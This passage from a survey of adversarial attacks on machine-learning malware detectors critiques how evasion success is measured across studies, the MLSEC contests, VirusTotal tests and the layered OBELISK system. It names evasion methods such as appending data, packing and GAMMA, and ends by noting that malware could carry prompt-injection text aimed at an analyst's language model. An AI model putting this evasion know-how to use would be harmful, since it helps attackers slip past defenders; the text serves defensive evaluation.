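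The weakest model largely determines the size of the common set. Here that is the version that detects 31.3% of malware, so including it removed many files from the comparison of the other eight. The remaining files are probably harder to disguise than average, because even this model detects them. ASR on the common set is good for ranking models, but it probably understates how often an attack would succeed on all the malware a given model detects. A tester could keep more files by comparing models two at a time, and could also report each model's ASR on all the files it detects.

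The common set also changes with the threshold, which makes one of the study's clearest trends harder to interpret. For the model trained on weak PGD with the older files unaltered, the weaker PGD attack had an average ASR of 40% at an FPR of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. But the five common sets together contain 623 files at 0.5% and 2,152 at 2%, so the three rates come from different sets of malware. At least one model had missed each of the added files at the stricter setting. These files are probably easier to disguise, so the fall in ASR might be steeper on a fixed group of files. Because PGD does not depend on the threshold, Li and colleagues could have checked this by recalculating the ASR for the same 623 files at the other two settings.

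The thresholds are based on few files. If Li and colleagues split the benign files from the older period the same way as the malware, each threshold depends on about 2,000 benign files, and an FPR of 0.5% means about ten false alarms.

On the common set, MalGuise succeeded on more than 90% of files against MalConv and on an average of 13% against AdvDA. Because the files were the same, easier malware is unlikely to explain the gap. The comparison is still loose, since Li and colleagues ran the MalConv test only as a check, at an FPR of 1%, while the 13% is an average over three settings. They attribute AdvDA's resistance to its image network and its adaptation to new malware, but did not test the two separately. Testing an image network without the monthly adaptation would show which of them matters.

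### When an analyst reviews unusual files

Some operators deal with concept drift by sending unusual files to an analyst. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* examines this arrangement with files from BODMAS and AndroZoo. A drift detector selects the files that least resemble the training data (the top 500 in most experiments), and the analyst blocks any that are malicious. An altered file evades detection only if the classifier labels it benign and the drift detector does not select it.

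Under this definition, a larger change can make an attack less successful. With the drift detector CADE, the overall ASR on BODMAS rose as the permitted changes grew, then fell because CADE flagged heavily altered files as unlike the training data. A tester who counted only the classifier's mistakes would have missed the decline. The effect depends on the drift detector, since another detector, Transcendent, could accept some files that CADE would flag.

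The attack changed only feature lists, but within fairly strict limits. On BODMAS, it could only raise the 17 of 2,381 features that an attacker can increase without breaking the program. The rates cover all the malware in the classifier's training set, so the classifier had already seen the unaltered versions and probably missed few of them before the attack. The rates could be higher on new malware.

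### Comparing detectors on the same files

*EXE-Bench* (2026) trains a range of Windows detectors on the same files and attacks them with the same software library. It uses the programs behind the 2017 edition of EMBER, which had to come from VirusTotal because Anderson and Roth released only features. Of the 400,000 malicious files, 399,992 were still available, but only 349,994 of the 400,000 benign ones were. A detector trained on the recovered files was therefore trained on slightly different benign software than the original 2018 detector, and the same threshold may give a different FPR. To measure ageing, *EXE-Bench* tests the detectors on a separate collection from 2022, divided into three-month periods.

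Results may not carry over between datasets even when they share a feature format. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) trains detectors on combinations of datasets that all use version 2 of the EMBER features. Detectors trained without a collection called ERMDS did much worse on it, but adding ERMDS to the training data lowered performance on SOREL-20M. Since the feature lists were compatible, differences between the files caused these weaker results.

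Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026), in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, show how much cleaning a familiar dataset may need before a comparison is fair. Their detector gives a text description of each program to a language model that returns probabilities instead of written answers. Keeping only one file from each group with identical code reduced the number of malicious files in BODMAS from 57,293 to 11,562. In a pilot test, the compilation year alone separated malicious from benign files with a ROC AUC of 0.83, because the two classes came from different sources and periods. They removed the compilation date and similar details before training.

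Basciano and colleagues set the threshold for a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% on separate benign files, but the actual rate on the test files was 1.45%. At that threshold, the detector caught 93.47% of the malware. Joyce and colleagues report a similar 94.48% for EMBER2024, but the two figures do not show which detector is better because they come from different years, file formats and FPRs. At an FPR of 0.1%, Basciano and colleagues' detector caught 59.15%, but they had to choose that threshold using the test files.

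## Contests, commercial products and layered detectors, 2019–2026

In a public contest, the organisers choose the files and the target model and decide what counts as a success, and outsiders compete under the same rules. Researchers who publish an attack usually make those choices themselves. The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) ran contests on Windows malware from 2019 to 2021 and on phishing pages in 2021 and 2022.

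### Fifty programs against three released models

Hyrum Anderson, then at the security company Endgame, started the contest with MRG Effitas, a company that tests antivirus products. Contestants received 50 malicious Windows programs and the code and parameters of three models: MalConv, the EMBER 2018 boosted trees, and a version of MalConv without negative weights. This last model counts only evidence of malice, so adding harmless-looking content to a program should do little to lower the program's malware score. An altered program earned one point for each model it evaded, for a maximum of 150 points.

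Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* explains that the organisers set the thresholds so that each model detected all 50 programs before the attack. Every model's evasion rate therefore had the same denominator. At these thresholds, the EMBER model had a false positive rate below 0.5%, but both neural networks wrongly flagged more than half of all benign files, so a malicious program had to look more benign than most benign software to evade them.

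Researchers continued to use the contest's models after it ended. Song and colleagues attacked its copies of MalConv and EMBER, and a 2026 study described below uses its EMBER model as a surrogate. Anyone who reuses the models has to report the threshold, because an attack that fails at the contest's setting could easily succeed at a false positive rate of 1%.

The organisers checked that altered malware still worked by running it in a VMRay sandbox, an isolated system that records a program's behaviour. According to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, this check was the hardest part to get right. For about three weeks the site accepted some broken programs and rejected some working ones, and a few contestants believed they had the maximum score until the organisers found the error.

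About 70 people registered for the contest, and 11 evaded at least one model. William Fleshman was the first to score 150 points, a few hours ahead of another contestant. The successful entries appended data, added sections or packed the program, but none of these methods worked on every file. Adding sections stopped certain programs from running, and packing worked on only some files.

An antivirus product could still catch files that had earned a perfect score. MRG Effitas found that ordinary signature scanning, which looks for known byte patterns, caught most of the programs with appended data. Elastic had called the three targets "naked" models because they lacked the lists of known good and bad files that products keep.

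### Secret models and a scoring error

In 2020 the organisers added a track for defenders, who submitted their own detectors. Only two entries were valid, and attackers then faced those two as black boxes, along with the released EMBER model. Ties went to the contestant who had used fewer queries. CUJO AI, the network security company that now co-organised the contest, reports in *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) that contestants submitted files more slowly and cautiously under this rule.

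Erwin Quiring, Lukas Pirch and colleagues won the defender track with PEberus, which they describe in *Against All Odds* (2020). PEberus combines several different classifiers with a stateful defence, which takes earlier submissions into account. Most tests in the research literature could not measure the benefit of such a defence because they score each altered file independently of earlier attempts.

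The sandbox check failed again, and this time it affected the initial result. During the last five days, the site accepted every altered program as working, even if it crashed. The organisers declared Ryan Reeves the winner and discovered the fault only when they read his solution. After they corrected the scores, Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin took first place. Many published attack success rates (ASRs) depend on a similar automatic check, and rivals examine few of them this closely.

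Ceschin and Botacin had also submitted one of the two secret detectors, so they knew one of their targets well. About 60 people registered, and five evaded at least one model with malware that still worked.

### A rate per submission and a rate per file

The 2021 contest had six detectors from contestants, each with a false positive rate below 1% on files the contestants had not seen. For the first time, nobody achieved a perfect score in the malware track.

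CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that attackers made almost 90,000 malware submissions and that the best detectors missed fewer than 0.2% of them. Yet the leading contestants each got between 25 and 32 programs past every detector.

The first figure is per submission and the second is per program. If an attacker submits 500 versions of one program and only the last evades detection, the success rate is 0.2% per submission but 100% per program. The rate per submission can be useful to a defender who blocks a source after a few suspicious files, but it is a poor measure of how hard a program is to disguise, because every failed attempt lowers it, including attempts by contestants with little skill.

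Attackers' effort can also be counted in different ways. Ceschin and Botacin, who won again, used 600 queries for 196 evasions, or about three queries per evasion. CUJO AI describes this as one query for every two evasions, which is right if sending a file to all six detectors counts as a single query.

| Contest | Target models | Attackers' access | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, malware | 3 released models | Code and parameters | 150 of 150 points |
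| 2020, malware | The EMBER model and 2 secret ones | Full access to EMBER, queries to the others | Maximum score |
| 2021, malware | 6 detectors from contestants | Queries, plus knowledge of their own entries | 196 evasions, not a perfect score |
| 2021, phishing | 7 models from CUJO AI | Queries | 70 of 70 points, by four teams |

The results do not show that detectors improved between 2019 and 2021, because the files, models and access changed each year.

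### Phishing pages and a change of input

The phishing track was meant for people without experience of Windows malware. As CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) explains, the company made ten phishing pages and asked contestants to get each one past seven models. A page passed a model if its score fell below 0.1 and an automated Chrome browser still displayed it exactly as before. This check is much simpler than running malware in a sandbox, but it doesn't test whether the page would still collect a password.

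CUJO AI's staff expected that a trick would work on all ten pages or on none, so they varied the difficulty of the models instead. The first model accepted features of any size, and each later one limited the range of more features, which stopped contestants from using extreme values. A team with one good trick could expect to win most of the 70 points, so the points are far from 70 independent trials.

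Four of the nine participants scored 70 points. The winning team needed 320 queries and the fourth-placed team 9,982. The last-placed contestant made 110,222 queries and scored 3 points. CUJO AI's own testers, who knew something about the system, had needed about 5,000. Judged by query count alone, the last-placed contestant would have seemed the most dangerous attacker.

The published solutions from the first- and third-placed teams kept the phishing content in a form that the models could not interpret until a browser displayed the page. For the next contest, CUJO AI had a browser process each page first and trained some of the models on the result. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports that the earlier tricks stopped working. The perfect scores of 2021 had exposed a difference between the detector's input and what a visitor saw, and more training data of the same kind would probably not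 have fixed it.

The 2022 contest had no malware tracks and no limit on queries. It received 78,214 phishing submissions, and the winner, Biagio Montaruli, did not make the most queries.

### An Android contest with fixed attacks

ELSA, a European Union project on safe and secure AI, organised a separate contest to test Android detectors for the April 2025 SaTML machine-learning security conference. ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* lists the contest's three subjects as feature-space attacks, problem-space attacks and changes in the data over time.

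Participants trained a detector on the contest's dataset, tested it with the organisers' code and submitted the results. No one attacked the entries by hand. In the problem-space track, the winner was the detector with the highest true positive rate (TPR) under attack, according to *DeepTrust* (2025), a paper on one of the entries. Ties were broken by the TPR without an attack, then by the false positive rate.

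Entries in that track also needed an FPR of at most 1%, which stops a team from winning simply by labeling more apps malicious. None of the four Android classifiers that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked would have met this limit in their tests.

Fixed attacks make the entries easy to compare, since every detector faces the same changes. But participants can examine the attack code before they train, and the Rubik experiments showed that training against one Android attack may give little protection against another. In MLSEC, attackers adapted to each target, but the results were harder to compare because they depended on who entered and how much time each entrant spent.

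### What a VirusTotal count shows

Researchers often test commercial antivirus products by uploading a malicious program to VirusTotal before and after altering it and comparing how many products flag each version. This takes little effort and covers about 70 products at once.

The 2020 MLSEC organisers tested a group of products on ten of the contest's programs. On average, 79% of the products detected the originals and 62% detected the winners' altered versions. Two simple changes that were not aimed at any machine-learning model lowered the average to 65% and 53% respectively. The winning attack therefore had no clear advantage over much cruder changes against these products. Some products flagged an altered file but not the original.

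A drop in the average number of products that detect each file is not enough to work out an attack's success rate against any one product. Suppose 50 products detect every file in a set before an attack, and the average falls to 30 afterwards. The same 20 products may now miss every file, or each of the 50 may miss 40% of the files. In the first case, the attack never evades the other 30 products. In the second, it evades each of them 40% of the time. A tester needs each product's verdict on each file to distinguish these cases.

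Košťál and Jureček summarise averages for two attack tools that have the same limitation. GAMMA reduced the average number of detections per file, across 200 files, from 46.56 to 34.50. Gym-malware lowered the median for one set of files from 54 of 65 products to 26, but random changes lowered it further, to 16. In both cases many products still flagged the typical altered file, even after the random changes.

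The reason for a detection is also unclear. When MRG Effitas packed the Windows calculator, a harmless program, several machine-learning products on VirusTotal flagged it. A product that flags packed malware may likewise be reacting to the packer. If so, it would also raise false alarms on legitimate packed software, and a test that uploads only malware would not reveal this.

VirusTotal results also depend on the date. Dell'Orco, Valeriani and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging antivirus against elusive Android malware over time*, hid malicious code in ordinary Android apps and repeated their tests at five intervals. The antivirus products soon detected the altered apps, but often with poor signatures, and some began to flag the original app with nothing hidden in it. Uploading files several times while developing an attack may therefore change the result, and a team that repeats the test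 a year later is testing updated products.

A scanner on VirusTotal may be set up differently from the same company's product on a customer's computer, and may lack that product's behaviour monitoring. If the scanner misses a file on VirusTotal on a given day, the complete product might still stop the file when it runs.

### Research models and commercial products

Attacks that work on research models are often much less effective against commercial products, but the gap varies widely. The table uses the figures that Košťál and Jureček collected from the tools' developers.

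| Attack | Success on research models | Success on commercial products |
|---|---|---|
| AMG | 53.84% on EMBER | 2.31% on average |
| MAB-Malware | 74% to 97% on EMBER and MalConv | 32% to 48% |
| GAMMA, run by MalwareTotal's developers | 74.26% on EMBER | 17.33% and 14.93% |
| MalwareTotal | 98.67% on EMBER | 92.63% and 98.52% |

AMG's low rate is a result of transfer, since the tool was trained to evade EMBER rather than the products. MAB-Malware can target an antivirus product in a virtual machine, so its higher rates may come partly from attacking the products directly. The rows also involve different products, files and dates. The ratio of 2.31% to 53.84% cannot be used to convert other research results into rates for products.

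MalwareTotal shows almost no gap between its results on EMBER and on two commercial products. Its developers ran the test themselves and did not name the products, so the result needs independent repetition. It is still a reason not to assume commercial products are safe from these attacks. In the same comparison, GAMMA did far worse on the two products than on EMBER, which suggests the products were not simply easy targets.

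Products can also miss altered malware that research models detect. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) made small changes to malicious files and tested them against four antivirus products and two machine-learning models. After the changes, all four products missed many more files. The models' confidence changed by less than 1% on average, and the few files that evaded them had already been close to the detection threshold. Making more changes of the same kind did not help files evade the models.

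This pattern would be expected if the products relied heavily on exact signatures, which a small change can break. Song and colleagues compared how three antivirus engines responded to their attack and suggested that two made more use of machine learning than the third. Without knowing how a product works, a tester cannot tell whether an attack defeated its machine-learning model, its signatures or both.

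### OBELISK, a detector in three stages

Researchers have built their own layered detectors to study such combinations. SLIFER, from 2025, links existing models in sequence. It showed that labeling files that crash a stage as malicious causes more false alarms, while labeling them as benign lets malware through.

OBELISK, which Ponte and colleagues built for their 2026 study, is a later system by several of the same researchers. A file passes through up to three stages:

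1. A signature stage blocks files that match any of 236 public malware rules and approves files on a list of 2,648 known Windows programs. Ponte and colleagues had discarded every rule that flagged a benign training file.
2. A static model, made of boosted trees that read EMBER features, scores the remaining files.
3. A dynamic model, a neural network called Nebula, reads a report of what the program did in an emulator, software that imitates Windows.

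The last stage, emulation, takes about 8.1 seconds per file, compared with about 0.26 seconds to extract the EMBER features. In the standard version of OBELISK, the static model can only block a file or pass it on, so nearly every benign program goes through emulation. The average decision takes at least four seconds.

The faster versions let the static model approve files too. If *p* is the model's estimated probability that a file is malicious, a setting *δ* divides the files as follows:

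- *p* ≤ *δ*: benign, with no further check
- *δ* < *p* < 1 − *δ*: sent to the dynamic model
- *p* ≥ 1 − *δ*: malicious

At the largest *δ* in the study, about 0.037, the system approves a file with a score of 0.03 immediately, blocks one with 0.97 and emulates one with 0.5. Raising *δ* saves time because fewer files need emulation, but it also widens the range of scores at which an attacker's file is approved without emulation.

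Ponte and colleagues also tried training the later stages only on files that the earlier stages had not settled.

| Version | Files used to train the static model | Reports used to train the dynamic model | Can the static model approve files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100,212 | 67,611 | No |
| OBV1 | 100,212 | 67,611 | Yes |
| OBV2 | 79,319 | 67,611 | Yes |
| OBV3 | 79,319 | 3,373 to 59,461, depending on *δ* | Yes |

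The 37 systems were the standard version and OBV1, OBV2 and OBV3 at 12 values of *δ* each, all set to an FPR of about 1%. OBV3 with the largest *δ* was the fastest to train and still caught about 96% of unaltered malware. The standard version, OBV1 and OBV2 each took at least 100 hours to train, mostly because of emulation. A buyer who looked only at speed and ordinary detection would probably choose OBV3.

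### Four levels of attacker knowledge

Ponte and colleagues started with 700 malicious programs, 100 from each of seven families. They altered them with GAMMA, which copies in benign content, and with a method that appends data. Each attack could make up to 500 queries to the model used to prepare it. They then ran the altered files through all 37 systems.

The attacker's knowledge determined which model they used to prepare the attack. The last column gives the approximate share of attacks that the signature stage stopped in the standard version.

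| What the attacker knows | Where the attack was prepared | Stopped by signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the system | The EMBER model from the 2019 contest | 75% |
| The signatures | The signatures and the contest model | 25% |
| The static model | OBELISK's own static model | 75% |
| The signatures and the static model | Both of OBELISK's first two stages | 25% |

Signatures, the oldest technique in the system, stopped three-quarters of the attacks while they were secret, but only a quarter once the attacker knew them. Knowing the static model did not help an attacker evade the signatures. Attackers learning the signatures is a realistic risk, because many products store them on the user's computer.

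The 75% probably reflects more than the rules' ability to recognise malware. Signatures correctly classified only about 13% of the ordinary test files. Even if nearly all of those files were malicious, they would make up little more than a quarter of the malware, close to the 25% that remained when the attacker knew the rules. Ponte and colleagues note that the benign content GAMMA copies can trigger a signature. Much of the extra protection may therefore have come from content the attack added, and an attacker could have reduced it by copying different content.

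Another problem is that Ponte and colleagues collected the signatures in April 2025, while the malware dates from 2022. Analysts may therefore have written some of the rules after seeing the same families or even the same files, and a product in 2022 would not have had those rules. This breaks the principle behind the *TESSERACT* time rule, although the static and dynamic models were trained on malware older than the test set's.

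### How filtering for speed weakened the system

Ponte and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of the available methods got a program past the whole system. By this measure, the standard version was the most robust at almost every level of attacker knowledge. OBV1 and OBV2 came next, at moderate values of *δ*, and OBV3 was the weakest.

Two effects explain most of this. When *δ* is large, files that get a very low score from the static model never reach the dynamic one, so an attacker only has to fool the static model. And the dynamic model in the fastest version of OBV3, trained on only 3,373 reports, stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. It had seemed adequate on unaltered files because the earlier stages classified most of them.

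All three faster versions were most robust at intermediate values of *δ*. With the best setting, the share of attacked malware that OBV3 caught was on average less than 10% below the standard version's, and it was still much quicker to train. Ponte and colleagues recommend this setting to operators with no single overriding constraint, and the standard version to those who can wait several seconds per file.

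Failed attacks also slowed the system, because altered programs are larger and those that pass the first two stages must be emulated. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether an attacker could deliberately overload the dynamic stage.

They prepared every attack on the first one or two stages and transferred it to the complete system, because waiting for the emulator after each query would have taken too long. An attacker who could query the whole system might do better. None of their attacks was designed to mislead the dynamic stage, for example by changing how a program behaves. The system is therefore probably less robust against a determined attacker than they measured.

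Some choices affect the comparison in less predictable ways. Ponte and colleagues set the thresholds using the test files and excluded programs that failed during processing, which a real product would still have to classify. About half of the benign test programs date from 2024, two years after the malware. These choices matter less for the ranking of the 37 systems, which were all tested on the same files, than for the exact rates a company should expect.

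### What public benchmarks leave out

Most public tools and contests alter a compiled program. Elastic points out that real attackers more often change the source code or the way they compile it. Those changes can affect every part of the file, and a detector that resists appended data may have no defence against them. A benchmark that covered them would need malware source code, which is harder to obtain and riskier to share than the disarmed files in SOREL-20M.

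Dynamic analysis is another gap. According to Ponte and colleagues, the published attacks on it have no public code, depend on unmaintained software, or alter only feature lists. Commercial testing organisations run complete products on closed sets of files and publish detection and false alarm rates, but these results do not show how well a product resists malware altered to evade it.

A typical benchmark also ends with a verdict on one file. It does not measure whether a defender would notice hundreds of similar failed attempts, how soon the vendor would issue a new signature, or what an analyst would do with a file that the system could not classify.

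A malicious program can also contain text intended to mislead a language model that an analyst uses to examine it. The prompt-injection test sets described earlier mostly put such text in emails, documents and tool outputs, while the Windows malware datasets label families and file behaviour but not instructions aimed at a language model. A suitable test would need working malware with and without the text, and a record of both the classifier's verdict and the language model's conclusion.
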